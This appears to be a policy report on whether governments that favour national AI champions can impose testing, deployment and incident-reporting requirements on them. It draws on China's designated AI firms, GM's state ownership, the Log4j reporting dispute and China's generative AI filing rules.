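# National AI champions and the power of governments to impose safety requirements on them

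## What a national AI champion is, and what it takes to regulate one

A national champion is a company that a government favours as its country's standard-bearer in an industry. The Brazilian state founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969, supported it with subsidies and preferential orders, and privatised it in 1994. In 1968 the British government used research subsidies to merge several domestic computer firms into ICL. Both examples come from the OECD's *Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009), which lists the usual tools as state aid, arranged domestic mergers and opposition to foreign takeovers. Its background paper argues that the case for champions is weak, partly because governments probably cannot tell in advance which firm will succeed.

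Governments now favour AI companies too, mostly to keep up with other countries or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Citizens and legislators expect the same governments to make those companies test their systems, hold back dangerous ones and report accidents. Favouring a company could plausibly either weaken or strengthen a government's power over it, probably depending on the form the favour takes.

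The most explicit form is designation, in which a government formally names a firm as a champion. China's science ministry began doing this for AI in 2017. Designation need not involve money, but a government that owns shares in a firm gains or loses with the firm's value. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump has raised the idea of stakes in the leading AI developers, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A government can also buy from a firm through public contracts or supply it with computing power, which AI developers need in very large amounts. Von Thun's *To Innovate or to Regulate?* describes the European Commission's plans, set out in January 2024, to open the EU's public supercomputers to European AI startups. Politicians can also back companies without giving them any title, investment or contract.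 Von Thun gives the example of European policymakers who worked to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because they feared that Europe would fall behind.

Plenty of industrial policy creates no champion. The OECD's *Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) separates horizontal measures, such as a research tax credit open to every firm, from targeted measures that only some firms can use. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a supercomputer open to all startups may mainly help the one or two large enough to use its full capacity.

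### Three kinds of safety requirement

A safety requirement is a binding duty to evaluate a system, limit its deployment or report incidents. Much of what governments currently do with AI developers is not binding. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, as Fortune (2026) reported, but developers take part voluntarily.

To evaluate a model, a regulator needs access to it before release, staff who can design tests that the developer has not already optimised for, and enough computing power to run them. Tech Policy Press points out that companies hold most of the data and computing power needed for outside audits, and that the US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an evaluation body with early access to every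 leading developer's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

A deployment limit forbids a release, or restricts who may use a system and for what. To impose one, a government needs testing skill less than it needs clear authority, a standard for when to use it, and a willingness to face customers who lose the service. In June 2026 the Trump administration abruptly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, which then suspended both for all users (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026, *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*). The government believed that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Even so, The Cairo Review found no settled answer on who had the authority to decide that a model should be delayed or withdrawn.

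Requiring incident reports is easier than using them. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), receives many more reports than it can follow up. According to Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), opening an investigation too early wastes scarce staff time and may push a manufacturer into a needless recall, while opening one late leaves people using a dangerous product. A regulator of AI incidents would face the same choice, with less experience in recognizing a serious pattern.

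### The four parts of enforcement capacity

Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to make a firm comply. It has four parts: information about the firm, legal authority over it, willingness to act, and a sanction the state can use without too much harm to itself. If any one is missing, the other three may be of little use. A state's favour towards a firm can strengthen or weaken each part.

A shareholder with a seat on the board may hear about a product's problems long before an outside inspector would, and a government that runs a firm's models on its own networks learns how they fail. But knowledge inside the state does not automatically reach the regulator. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury became the controlling shareholder of General Motors. For years the company's cars had carried a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and The Philadelphia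 Inquirer's *What the government knew or not* (2014) asked how the company's largest shareholder could have remained ignorant of it. Part of the reason is probably that the Treasury held the shares while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handled the defects. Favouring a champion can also make the state's information worse, because officials who rely on the firm for technical advice hear what it chooses to tell them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and nine of them described companies withholding or selectively releasing information to influence policy.

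Supporting a national champion can give a government legal powers that no legislature has granted. A government that buys a model or lends a firm a supercomputer can write testing and reporting duties into the contract. It can also hold a golden share, a very small stake that carries special rights such as a veto. These arrangements bind only the firm that signed them, and contractual duties usually end with the contract. The danger is that bargaining with individual firms replaces general law. Axios' *AI+ Government* described US policy in June 2026 as an "ad hoc system of company-specific interventions", with few published standards, and a regulator can hardly enforce unwritten ones. Governments may also deliberately reduce their own authority. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists regulatory loopholes among the ways states build up their own AI companies.

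Critics of state ownership worry most that a government will be less willing to regulate a company it partly owns. Huddleston and DeHaven object that a government with shares in an AI company would be regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once, with a direct financial interest in the company's success. That interest can be large. In 2010 a commentator at the Cato Institute calculated that GM would have to be worth at least $83 billion for taxpayers to get their money back, when its highest value ever had been $60 billion. In 2012 Republicans in Congress asked whether the government's financial interest in GM had softened NHTSA's investigation of battery fires in the Chevrolet Volt. They could point to the conflict of interest but had little evidence that it had affected the investigation. One lawmaker at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing conceded that it "remains to be seen" whether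 GM had received special treatment.

Publicly backing a firm also gives a minister a reason to want faults fixed early, because the minister will share the blame when the firm's product injures somebody. This incentive gets less attention than the pressure to go easy on the firm. It may lead the minister to raise problems privately rather than impose a public penalty, and outsiders can't easily distinguish private enforcement from no enforcement.

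The form of a state's favour matters most when it imposes sanctions. Suppose a state owns 10% of a company and fines it $100 million. The state's shares lose perhaps $10 million in value, but it collects $100 million, so ownership hardly discourages the fine. Ownership is a stronger deterrent to ordering the company to halt a product, because the state bears a tenth of the loss and collects nothing. If the state provides contracts or computing power, it can also withdraw them. Singh and Reuel mention cutting companies off from state-backed cloud computing or the electricity grid as ways of restraining them.

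Regulating a national champion becomes difficult when the state also needs the firm. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted a company whose models the government was already using on classified work. Two months later the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the blacklisting and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses, not compliance with a safety rule. But a regulator that threatened to cut off an indispensable supplier for failing a safety test would face the same problem.

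### Capture, forbearance and open political choice

When a favoured firm escapes a penalty, observers often call it regulatory capture, meaning that rules or their enforcement serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define the term more strictly, requiring that regulation move repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused part of the move. The fact that an industry benefits from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because mistakes, coincidence and good regulation can all benefit an industry.

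The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this an exceptionally demanding definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but they think careless accusations are the more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the value of regulation but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely.

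Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply or enforce a rule that it could enforce. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, stresses that such leniency is intentional and revocable, which separates it from incapacity. An agency that is lenient with everyone because it has no qualified testers is not forbearing, since nobody chose that outcome. American lawyers also use the word for a more formal power that lets an agency lift a statutory duty altogether, which Deacon treats as distinct from nonenforcement. Describing a regulator's behavior as forbearance does not imply a particular cause, though capture is one possibility.

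A government might openly announce that it will postpone a testing rule for two years because it puts economic growth ahead of the protection the rule would give. People may think this reckless, but under Wei and colleagues' definition it is not capture if it arose without industry influence, even if industry gains from it. In practice, it is often hard to tell whether industry influenced a decision. Fifteen of the 17 people they interviewed said that AI companies influence which problems policymakers take up and how they frame them, so a minister may sincerely hold a view about growth that the companies worked hard to spread. Announcing the decision openly at least allows voters and legislators to contest it.

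Two comparisons help to distinguish these explanations. The first is between a favoured firm and an unfavoured firm that did the same thing. A government that ranks growth above a safety rule should be lenient with both, so leniency for the champion alone suggests that its favoured status explains the treatment. The second compares how the government treated a single firm before and after it gained the state's favour. Neither comparison can establish capture without evidence of what the firm did to obtain the treatment, such as records of lobbying or private meetings.

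GM's ignition switch shows that comparing a regulator's conduct before and after a change in state ownership cannot by itself establish whether ownership affected it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the government began to investigate two months after it sold its last GM shares, which looks like forbearance by an owner protecting its investment. But a later House report, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), found that NHTSA "had ample information to identify a potential safety defect" as early as 2007, when the state owned no part of GM. The agency had failed to connect three separate crash investigations it had commissioned. A regulator that misses a defect before the state buys in may well keep missing it afterwards for the same reasons, though state ownership could still have made things worse.

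### Why champions are hard to compare with other firms

Governments usually choose firms as champions because they are already large and capable, and regulators would treat such firms differently anyway. Because of this selection problem, comparing how regulators treat champions and other firms does not isolate the effect of champion status.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, worked out how far this can go without any favouritism at all. He modelled a regulator that decides when to approve a new product, with drug approval as the main application. The regulator cannot observe the product's true danger, $\mu$. It sees only the harm that accumulates as trials proceed:

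$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma z(t)$$

Here $t$ is time, $\sigma$ measures how noisy the trials are, and $z(t)$ is a random term with mean zero and variance $t$. The regulator learns a little more about $\mu$ from each extra month of trials, but delay annoys the producer and the patients who want the drug. Approval is hard to reverse, so the regulator waits until the benefit of approving exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

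A regulator starts with less uncertainty about a new product when the firm has already submitted many others. It has less to learn by waiting, so it approves the product sooner. In Carpenter's model, this advantage can survive even when the familiar firm has a below-average reputation for safety. Regulators also approve the first drugs for a disease faster than later, better ones, because organised patients press hardest when no treatment exists. Large firms have a further advantage because they can afford delays that might ruin a startup. An AI regulator that had tested a dozen of a champion's models could easily behave the same way, even if it gave no thought to industrial policy.

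Counting investigations can also make a champion look persecuted simply because it is large. If two chatbots fail equally often per user, but one has 100 million users and the other a million, the larger will generate about a hundred times as many incident reports for regulators to investigate. Some governments also favour firms because they are failing, as with GM, so a poor safety record may predate the favour and may even have the same cause.

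A fairer test of favouritism compares changes in waiting times instead of their levels. Suppose a regulator took 40 days to clear a firm's products before the government named the firm a champion and 25 days afterwards, while clearance for a similar but unfavoured firm fell from 60 days to 50. The gap between them grew from 20 days to 25, so at most five days of it can be due to the title. Even those five could reflect better products, if the government picked the firm just as it was improving.

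For AI, the "before" half of this test is often missing. China's science ministry named its first champions years before the country had any rules for generative AI, so there is no record of how regulators applied those rules to the same firms before they had the title. The alternative is to compare champions with firms of similar size that did the same thing without state backing, but most countries have very few such firms.

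## China's fifteen designated AI firms and how regulators treated them

In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to each lead one field of AI. Baidu, which runs the country's main search engine, got autonomous driving. Alibaba's cloud computing division got "city brains", software that manages traffic and other urban services. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, got medical imaging, and the speech recognition company iFlytek got voice technology. Meng and Dai described the four as the government's first batch of national champions in AI in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*.

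SenseTime, a facial recognition company, joined them in 2018. On 29 August 2019 the ministry added ten more, which *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (Zhao, 2019) lists by name. One of them, Tomorrow Advancing Life, is the tutoring company better known as TAL. The table also gives the state's shareholding in each firm, taken from *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), which draws on company disclosures and government announcements up to December 2024.

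| Year | Firm | Assigned field | State equity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Alibaba Cloud | Smart cities | 0 |
| 2017 | Baidu | Autonomous vehicles | 0 |
| 2017 | Tencent | Medical imaging | 0 |
| 2017 | iFlytek | Voice | 13.25 |
| 2018 | SenseTime | Intelligent vision | 0 |
| 2019 | Yitu | Visual computing | 23.72 |
| 2019 | Mininglamp | Marketing | 0 |
| 2019 | Huawei | Basic software and hardware | 0 |
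| 2019 | Ping An | Financial inclusion | 13.43 |
| 2019 | Hikvision | Video perception | 41.6 |
| 2019 | JD.com | Supply chains | 0 |
| 2019 | Megvii | Visual perception | 0 |
| 2019 | Qihoo 360 | Security | 0.56 |
| 2019 | TAL | Education | 0 |
| 2019 | Xiaomi | Home automation | 0 |

The ministry's rules call for one firm in each clearly distinct field, yet four of the fifteen (SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision) specialise in software that interprets images or video. The ministry finished the list before large language models became widely used. The list has no field for chatbots and does not include DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese developer of large language models.

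### What the title demands and what it brings

China has formally designated each of the fifteen firms to lead research in its field and run an "open innovation platform" that opens the firm's tools to other companies. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019) sets the terms. A designated firm must do research, turn the results into products, share datasets and software, and help smaller companies build on them. It must also commit its own money, staff and infrastructure, and send the ministry an annual report through the provincial science department.

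A panel of experts examines each application, and the ministry chooses some of these experts from the people who run existing platforms. Staff at Baidu or Alibaba could therefore have helped choose the firms that joined in 2019.

The ministry gives the firms little cash and expects them to be the main source of funding. Access is probably the more valuable benefit. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists space to test driverless cars for Baidu, city infrastructure for Alibaba, public medical data for Tencent, the courts for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. Firms cannot always keep the data they are given access to. Cheng and Lim found a contract under which Yitu supplied facial recognition to a railway police bureau and had to hand over the custom source code, return all the data and delete its own copies. DigiChina also thought that the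 firms would probably have built such platforms without central planning, in which case the designation changed their behaviour less than the ministry might claim.

The guidance contains very little about safety. Firms should follow a set of national governance principles for AI and develop "responsible" AI, but they have no duty to test a system before release and face no limit on deployment. They must set up a system for reporting "important matters", which might include accidents, but the ministry does not define the phrase. The only sanction is closure of the platform, which the ministry will impose if the firm can no longer carry out its duties or if the platform has "a negative effect on society". The American translators summarised this as a right to close any platform at any time for any reason. That overstates the power, although the second ground is vague enough to come close. A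 firm whose platform was closed would lose its title and perhaps some access, but it would not have to take its products off the market.

The state even passes some responsibility for compliance to the champion. According to DigiChina, Alibaba must ensure that partners and developers using its city platform obey the laws on critical infrastructure. That may be sensible, since Alibaba can see activity that is mostly hidden from inspectors, but it also means that officials would learn of a partner's violation largely through Alibaba.

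The ministry has not withdrawn the scheme. The legal database China Justice Observer lists the guidance, which it translates as *Guidelines for the Construction of National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation Platform* (2019), as valid. But the scheme looks dormant as a way of naming firms, because Cheng and Lim compiled their list more than five years after the 2019 announcement and it has no entries from after that announcement. Other parts of the state have reused the term "open innovation platforms". The Guangxi Department of Science and Technology's *自治区科技厅关于印发《广西人工智能开放创新平台建设工作指引》的通知* (2025) created provincial platforms of that name, which are research institutes, joint innovation centres and joint laboratories with South-East Asian partners.

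A national platform called Huanxin followed in July 2025, guided by ministries including the body that supervises state-owned companies. China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) names the state telecom operator China Mobile as its leader, with private firms as participants. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that China Mobile presented version 2.0 a year later. The government had asked private companies to lead in 2017, so the choice of a state-owned one may signal a change of approach, though one platform is weak evidence.

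### Shares, board seats and political seats

Designation did not come with a state shareholding. Cheng and Lim put average state ownership across the fifteen firms at 6.17%, but Hikvision, the video surveillance company, accounts for nearly half of that. Without Hikvision the average is about 3.6%, and the median firm has no state equity.

The paper's text and table differ on how many of the firms have state shareholders. The text lists three, iFlytek, Ping An and Hikvision, while the table also shows state equity in Yitu and Qihoo 360. The 23.72% state holding in Yitu is the second-largest of the five. The text also describes Hikvision as majority state-owned, but the state's share is 41.6%. The table is the better guide because it gives a figure for each firm.

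The Chinese state has no direct stake in ten of the fifteen firms and only a trivial one in Qihoo 360, so it has little or no direct shareholding to protect when deciding whether to halt one of their products. If officials are reluctant to act against Baidu or Huawei, the value of state shares is unlikely to be the reason.

Where the state does hold shares in a firm, it can also gain representation on the firm's boards and committees. A subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a stake that had fallen to about 12% by 2021. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one director nominated by the subsidiary, which also has a representative on the supervisory board. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman and Communist Party secretary of a state-owned investment company sits on the board and its strategy and investment committee. These committees advise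 on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. A director could presumably ask about a failed safety test, but that is not part of the committees' formal role.

Golden shares give the state more power for less money. In China they are often stakes of 1%, with a veto that can cover investment decisions and executive appointments. The Communist Party first proposed them in 2013 for restructured state media companies. More recently, a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Both firms still have a zero in the table because Cheng and Lim measured ownership of the parent company wherever the parent was listed, so the table understates the state's position inside the two groups.

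This arrangement is attractive for a safety regulator because the shareholder is also a regulator, unlike the US Treasury when it owned shares in General Motors. The Cyberspace Administration supervises generative AI services, so a director who reports to its fund is already close to the people who would need the information. That closeness could also make the agency protective of companies it helps to steer. Cheng and Lim describe golden shares as a way to influence strategy and give no example of the state using one to stop or delay an unsafe AI product.

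In firms without state equity, the founder is often the link to the government. Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of JD.com have all held seats in China's legislature or its main political advisory body. These seats give officials and founders a way to press each other. Ma submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature on subjects such as the digital economy. In 2022, Li used his advisory seat to ask for policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars, the field in which Baidu is the designated champion. Designated firms also help to write technical standards. SenseTime represents computer vision companies in a national AI standards body, and iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei sit on its committees. These roles give the firms an early say over rules that will bind them, but they do not amount to capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, since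 asking for a policy does not show that the public lost by it.

### Regulation by incentive

Cheng and Lim's larger argument is that China's central government sets goals for AI, and provinces and cities then compete to meet them, mostly by paying companies. They think outsiders are wrong to picture this as a chain of commands from Beijing. Shenzhen, for example, has set aside up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research and the training of AI models. The Communist Party judges local officials partly on growth and technological upgrading, so attracting a famous AI company improves an official's chances of promotion.

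The same officials decide how strictly to apply many of the rules. Cheng and Lim call the result selective oversight. A city competing for a company may postpone a requirement, interpret it leniently, or let the company operate in a pilot zone where normal oversight is suspended. Firms can choose between cities, which gives them bargaining power they would lack against a single national regulator. Cheng and Lim's three examples are Baidu's permits to run driverless taxis in Wuhan and two cases involving drones. In 2017 Shaanxi province let JD.com test drone deliveries across its whole territory, well before national approval. In 2021 the food delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen, two years before the national aviation regulator formally approved them.

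These cases support the claim that local governments are lenient, but they do not link the leniency to champion status. JD.com got its permission two years before the science ministry designated it, and Meituan, which never had the title, received much the same treatment. Local governments were probably lenient because each company could offer them investment, jobs and a technology for officials to show off. If so, removing the national title would do little to make local oversight stricter.

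It is also unclear how much of this was forbearance, since there was not always a rule to enforce. China had no national regulation specific to drones when Meituan started. The current one took effect in January 2024. Shenzhen's officials were partly filling a gap in the law, but they could have said no, so they bear some responsibility for the risk.

Cheng and Lim also argue that politically connected firms are more likely to receive regulatory forbearance. They cite figures from a study of 6,541 firm-year observations from 2007 to 2018, which found that Chinese companies spend more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader arrives. This is decent evidence that companies try to buy goodwill, but the study did not measure whether the new leader then treats them more leniently.

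Local leniency has limits because the designated firms remain subject to national data protection and cybersecurity laws, which the central government has tightened in recent years. Cheng and Lim note that many of the companies list compliance with these laws as a burden in their annual reports.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Alibaba's status as a national AI champion did not spare it from the central government's crackdown on large technology companies between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to choose between its shopping sites and those of rivals. Alibaba, one of the first four champions, had by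 then held the title for more than three years.

Meituan, which did not have the title, offers a close comparison with Alibaba's antitrust case. In October 2021 the same authority fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for the same practice, in its case making restaurants deal with it exclusively. Alibaba's fine was 4% of its annual sales in China and Meituan's was 3%, so there is no sign here that the title reduced Alibaba's fine. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba was the larger company and its founder, Jack Ma, had angered officials in October 2020 with a speech attacking financial regulation. Alibaba's title also belonged to its cloud division, while the offence was in retail.

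TAL is the harsher case because the state acted much closer to the field in which it had named the firm a champion. In July 2021 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects for children in the nine years of compulsory schooling. They also barred companies that taught those subjects from raising money on the stock market. TAL's shares lost about 70% of their value in a single day as news of the rules spread, and its annual revenue fell from about $4.5 billion to about $1 billion within two years. The rules made no exception for TAL, which had to close the same kind of classes as New Oriental, a large competitor without the title. TAL still appears among the fifteen on Cheng and Lim's list of December 2024, so the government apparently left the title in place after shutting down most of the business.

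The Chinese state can badly hurt a national champion when it chooses to. In both cases it had enough information, clear authority and a sanction it was prepared to use despite the harm to investors and employees. But it was acting on concerns about competition, the cost of raising children and the political independence of rich founders. It did not punish either company for releasing an untested AI system or hiding an accident. The crackdown is therefore good evidence that champions are not untouchable in China, but much weaker evidence about how the state would act on AI safety. Willingness to act on one subject does not automatically carry over to another, and officials who want China to lead in AI have a reason to treat AI models more gently than tutoring.

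### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

One penalty against a designated firm did concern a duty to report danger. The Apache Software Foundation, an American organisation, maintains Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the foundation about a flaw in Log4j that could let an attacker take control of a machine remotely. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw fifteen days later, on 9 December, and only from a third party, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

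On 22 December, state-backed media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud to share information about cyber threats. According to the notice described in Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), the ministry would reassess the partnership after six months and might revive it, depending on the company's internal reforms.

Despite the penalty, Alibaba Cloud may not have broken a rule. China's regulation on software vulnerabilities had come into force that September. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region, 7 Jan. 2022* (2022) describes it as requiring companies to report a vulnerability within two days of discovery, which would have made the deadline 26 November. But the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* describes a rule that only "encourages" firms to tell the government first, and notes that the industry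 normally tells the software's maker first. Both accounts can be right if the duty depends on whose software it is. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* describes the rule this way, with companies required to report flaws in their own products but only encouraged to report flaws in other people's. Log4j belonged to Apache. However, Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the two-day duty as also applying to network operators, so it may have applied to Alibaba Cloud if the company used Log4j in its own services.

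On the narrower reading, the ministry punished a champion for failing to do something voluntary, which is the opposite of leniency. But the penalty was very small. The reports mention no fine, whereas eight months earlier the antitrust authority had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Alibaba Cloud lost some standing with the government, and perhaps some future state business, when Beijing was already asking state-owned companies to move their data from private clouds to a state-backed one.

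The sanction was also odd because the ministry complained that it had not received information, then suspended an arrangement for receiving it. For six months it presumably heard less from one of the country's largest cloud providers. A regulator that depends on a champion for expertise will often face this problem, because the privileges it can most easily withdraw are the ones that keep it informed. A fine would have avoided the problem, but the ministry may have lacked legal grounds for one.

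A government customer can write a much stiffer penalty into a contract. Cheng and Lim describe Huawei's agreement to provide cloud services to the government of Sichuan province. If Huawei fails to report a major cybersecurity incident promptly, or refuses to cooperate with the investigation, it must refund everything it has received under the contract and pay a further 20% of the contract's value. It may also have to compensate the government for any remaining losses. Being a customer gives the state more power over the firm, but the clause protects only the systems that Sichuan buys.

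The Cyberspace Administration of China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to designated and undesignated firms alike. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must report one to the agency's provincial branch within four hours. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of at least a million people or causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Companies must file a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Operators that had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time can expect leniency.

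These deadlines are much shorter than the two days in the vulnerability rule, and they apply to events that have already done damage. The rules define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or the data in them, so they would cover a large enough attack that stole user conversations from a champion's chatbot. They probably would not cover a chatbot that gave a user working instructions for a weapon, because every computer involved would have worked normally.

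The industry ministry has started to plan something closer to a reporting system for AI. In August 2026 the vice-minister Xin Guobin said that it would monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and build a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to 赵 and 周 (2026), *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. In their account, he announced no duty on developers to contribute to the database. Without one, the ministry could again learn about a champion's discovery from somebody else, as it did in December 2021.

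## China's generative AI rules: filing, testing and who passes

Before a Chinese company can offer a chatbot to the public, it must test the model's answers and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Designated champions and ordinary firms take the same test, so their records allow a rough comparison of how one regulator treats the two groups. The Cyberspace Administration mainly polices online content, while the science ministry, which promotes research, awarded the champion titles.

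### The route to market

China added its current requirements one at a time. Rules in force since March 2022 cover algorithms that recommend, rank or filter what people see online. The Cyberspace Administration issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. A company must register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the city of Guangzhou's guide for local companies, they submit a signed commitment, an account of how they manage algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the registry began as a way for officials to learn about services already running.

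In January 2023 a second set of rules extended registration to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for software-generated text, speech, music, images and virtual people. Both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must register, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). That June the Cyberspace Administration published a list with 41 entries. Large companies made up about half of it, according to TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023). They included the national champions Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, as well as Meituan and ByteDance, which don't have that title.

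Private companies do some of the enforcement. On 31 July 2023 a large app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) quotes the operator telling developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, this covers nearly any chatbot open to the public. The company tests its training data, its model and its safety measures, then applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the national office. If the national office accepts it, the service gets a filing number and a place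 on a public list.

A company that only builds on someone else's filed model has an easier route. It registers its app with the local cyberspace office and must show users the underlying model's name and number. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 registry records and puts the usual wait at two to three months for such apps and two to five months for new models. Chinese officials call the whole process filing, but a company must complete it before launch, so it works much like a licence.

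### How the draft became the final text

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023, took comments until 10 May and approved the final version internally on 23 May. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and Han Kun's marked-up comparison (2023) shows the change in scope word by word.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
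|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | Cyberspace Administration alone | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Using generative AI to serve the public; development and internal use are exempt |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that data is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
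| Illegal output | Provider must stop it recurring within three months | Provider must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for the correction |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Inspections | Provider describes its data, annotation and algorithms in detail | Shorter list of subjects, but provider must also give technical and data support |
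| Penalties | Suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine in the Measures themselves |

Sun and Zeng suggest that the security assessment offsets the lighter penalties. But Article 6 of the draft already required every public service to undergo an assessment, so the final text narrowed this duty too. The inspection clause is the main exception to the softening. Sun and Zeng read it as giving officials access to training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions. If they are right, the final text gave the regulator somewhat less authority over providers than the draft did, but better information about them.

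Removing the fines probably mattered little, since 100,000 yuan is about $14,000, a small sum for Baidu. The exemption for development matters more for AI safety, because it lets a company train a model of any power, and use it internally, without filing anything under the Measures.

There is decent evidence that industry helped bring about these changes. Sun and Zeng trace several of them to comments from industry and legal experts, and name six companies: Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk. All but CloudWalk are designated champions. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) also describes consultation with industry as the likely reason for the softer wording. Both accounts infer influence from the match between what companies wanted and what the regulator did, which is weaker evidence than a record of who asked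 for which clause. The Cyberspace Administration also approved its final text only 13 days after comments closed, so it may have decided on some of the changes beforehand.

The champions' prominence among the commenters could mean that the title gets a firm a better hearing, or equally that the science ministry had chosen large AI companies of the kind that comment on AI rules anyway. Either way, the softer clauses benefited every provider, including startups that competed with the champions. It's also unclear that the public lost much from most of these changes. The draft's duty on training data was close to impossible to meet, because no developer that trains on large amounts of internet text could ensure that all of it is accurate. Dropping the ban on profiling is harder to defend, because the ban protected users and would not have been technically difficult to follow.

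Other ministries may have had as much influence as the companies. The published order records that the state planning agency, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator approved the final text. The science ministry, which had named the champions, therefore helped to issue the rules that bind them. Sun and Zeng note that the final text added three articles in favour of business, one of which calls for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. They expect the science and industry ministries and the planning agency to promote AI while the Cyberspace Administration polices it. These roles are separate in enforcement, although they overlapped when the government wrote the rules.

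### The test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets out what the assessment involves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would be unlikely to have its application approved.

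The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- eight mostly political ones, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information, though the group also includes violence and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and so on;
- five commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property;
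- seven violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health;
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice.

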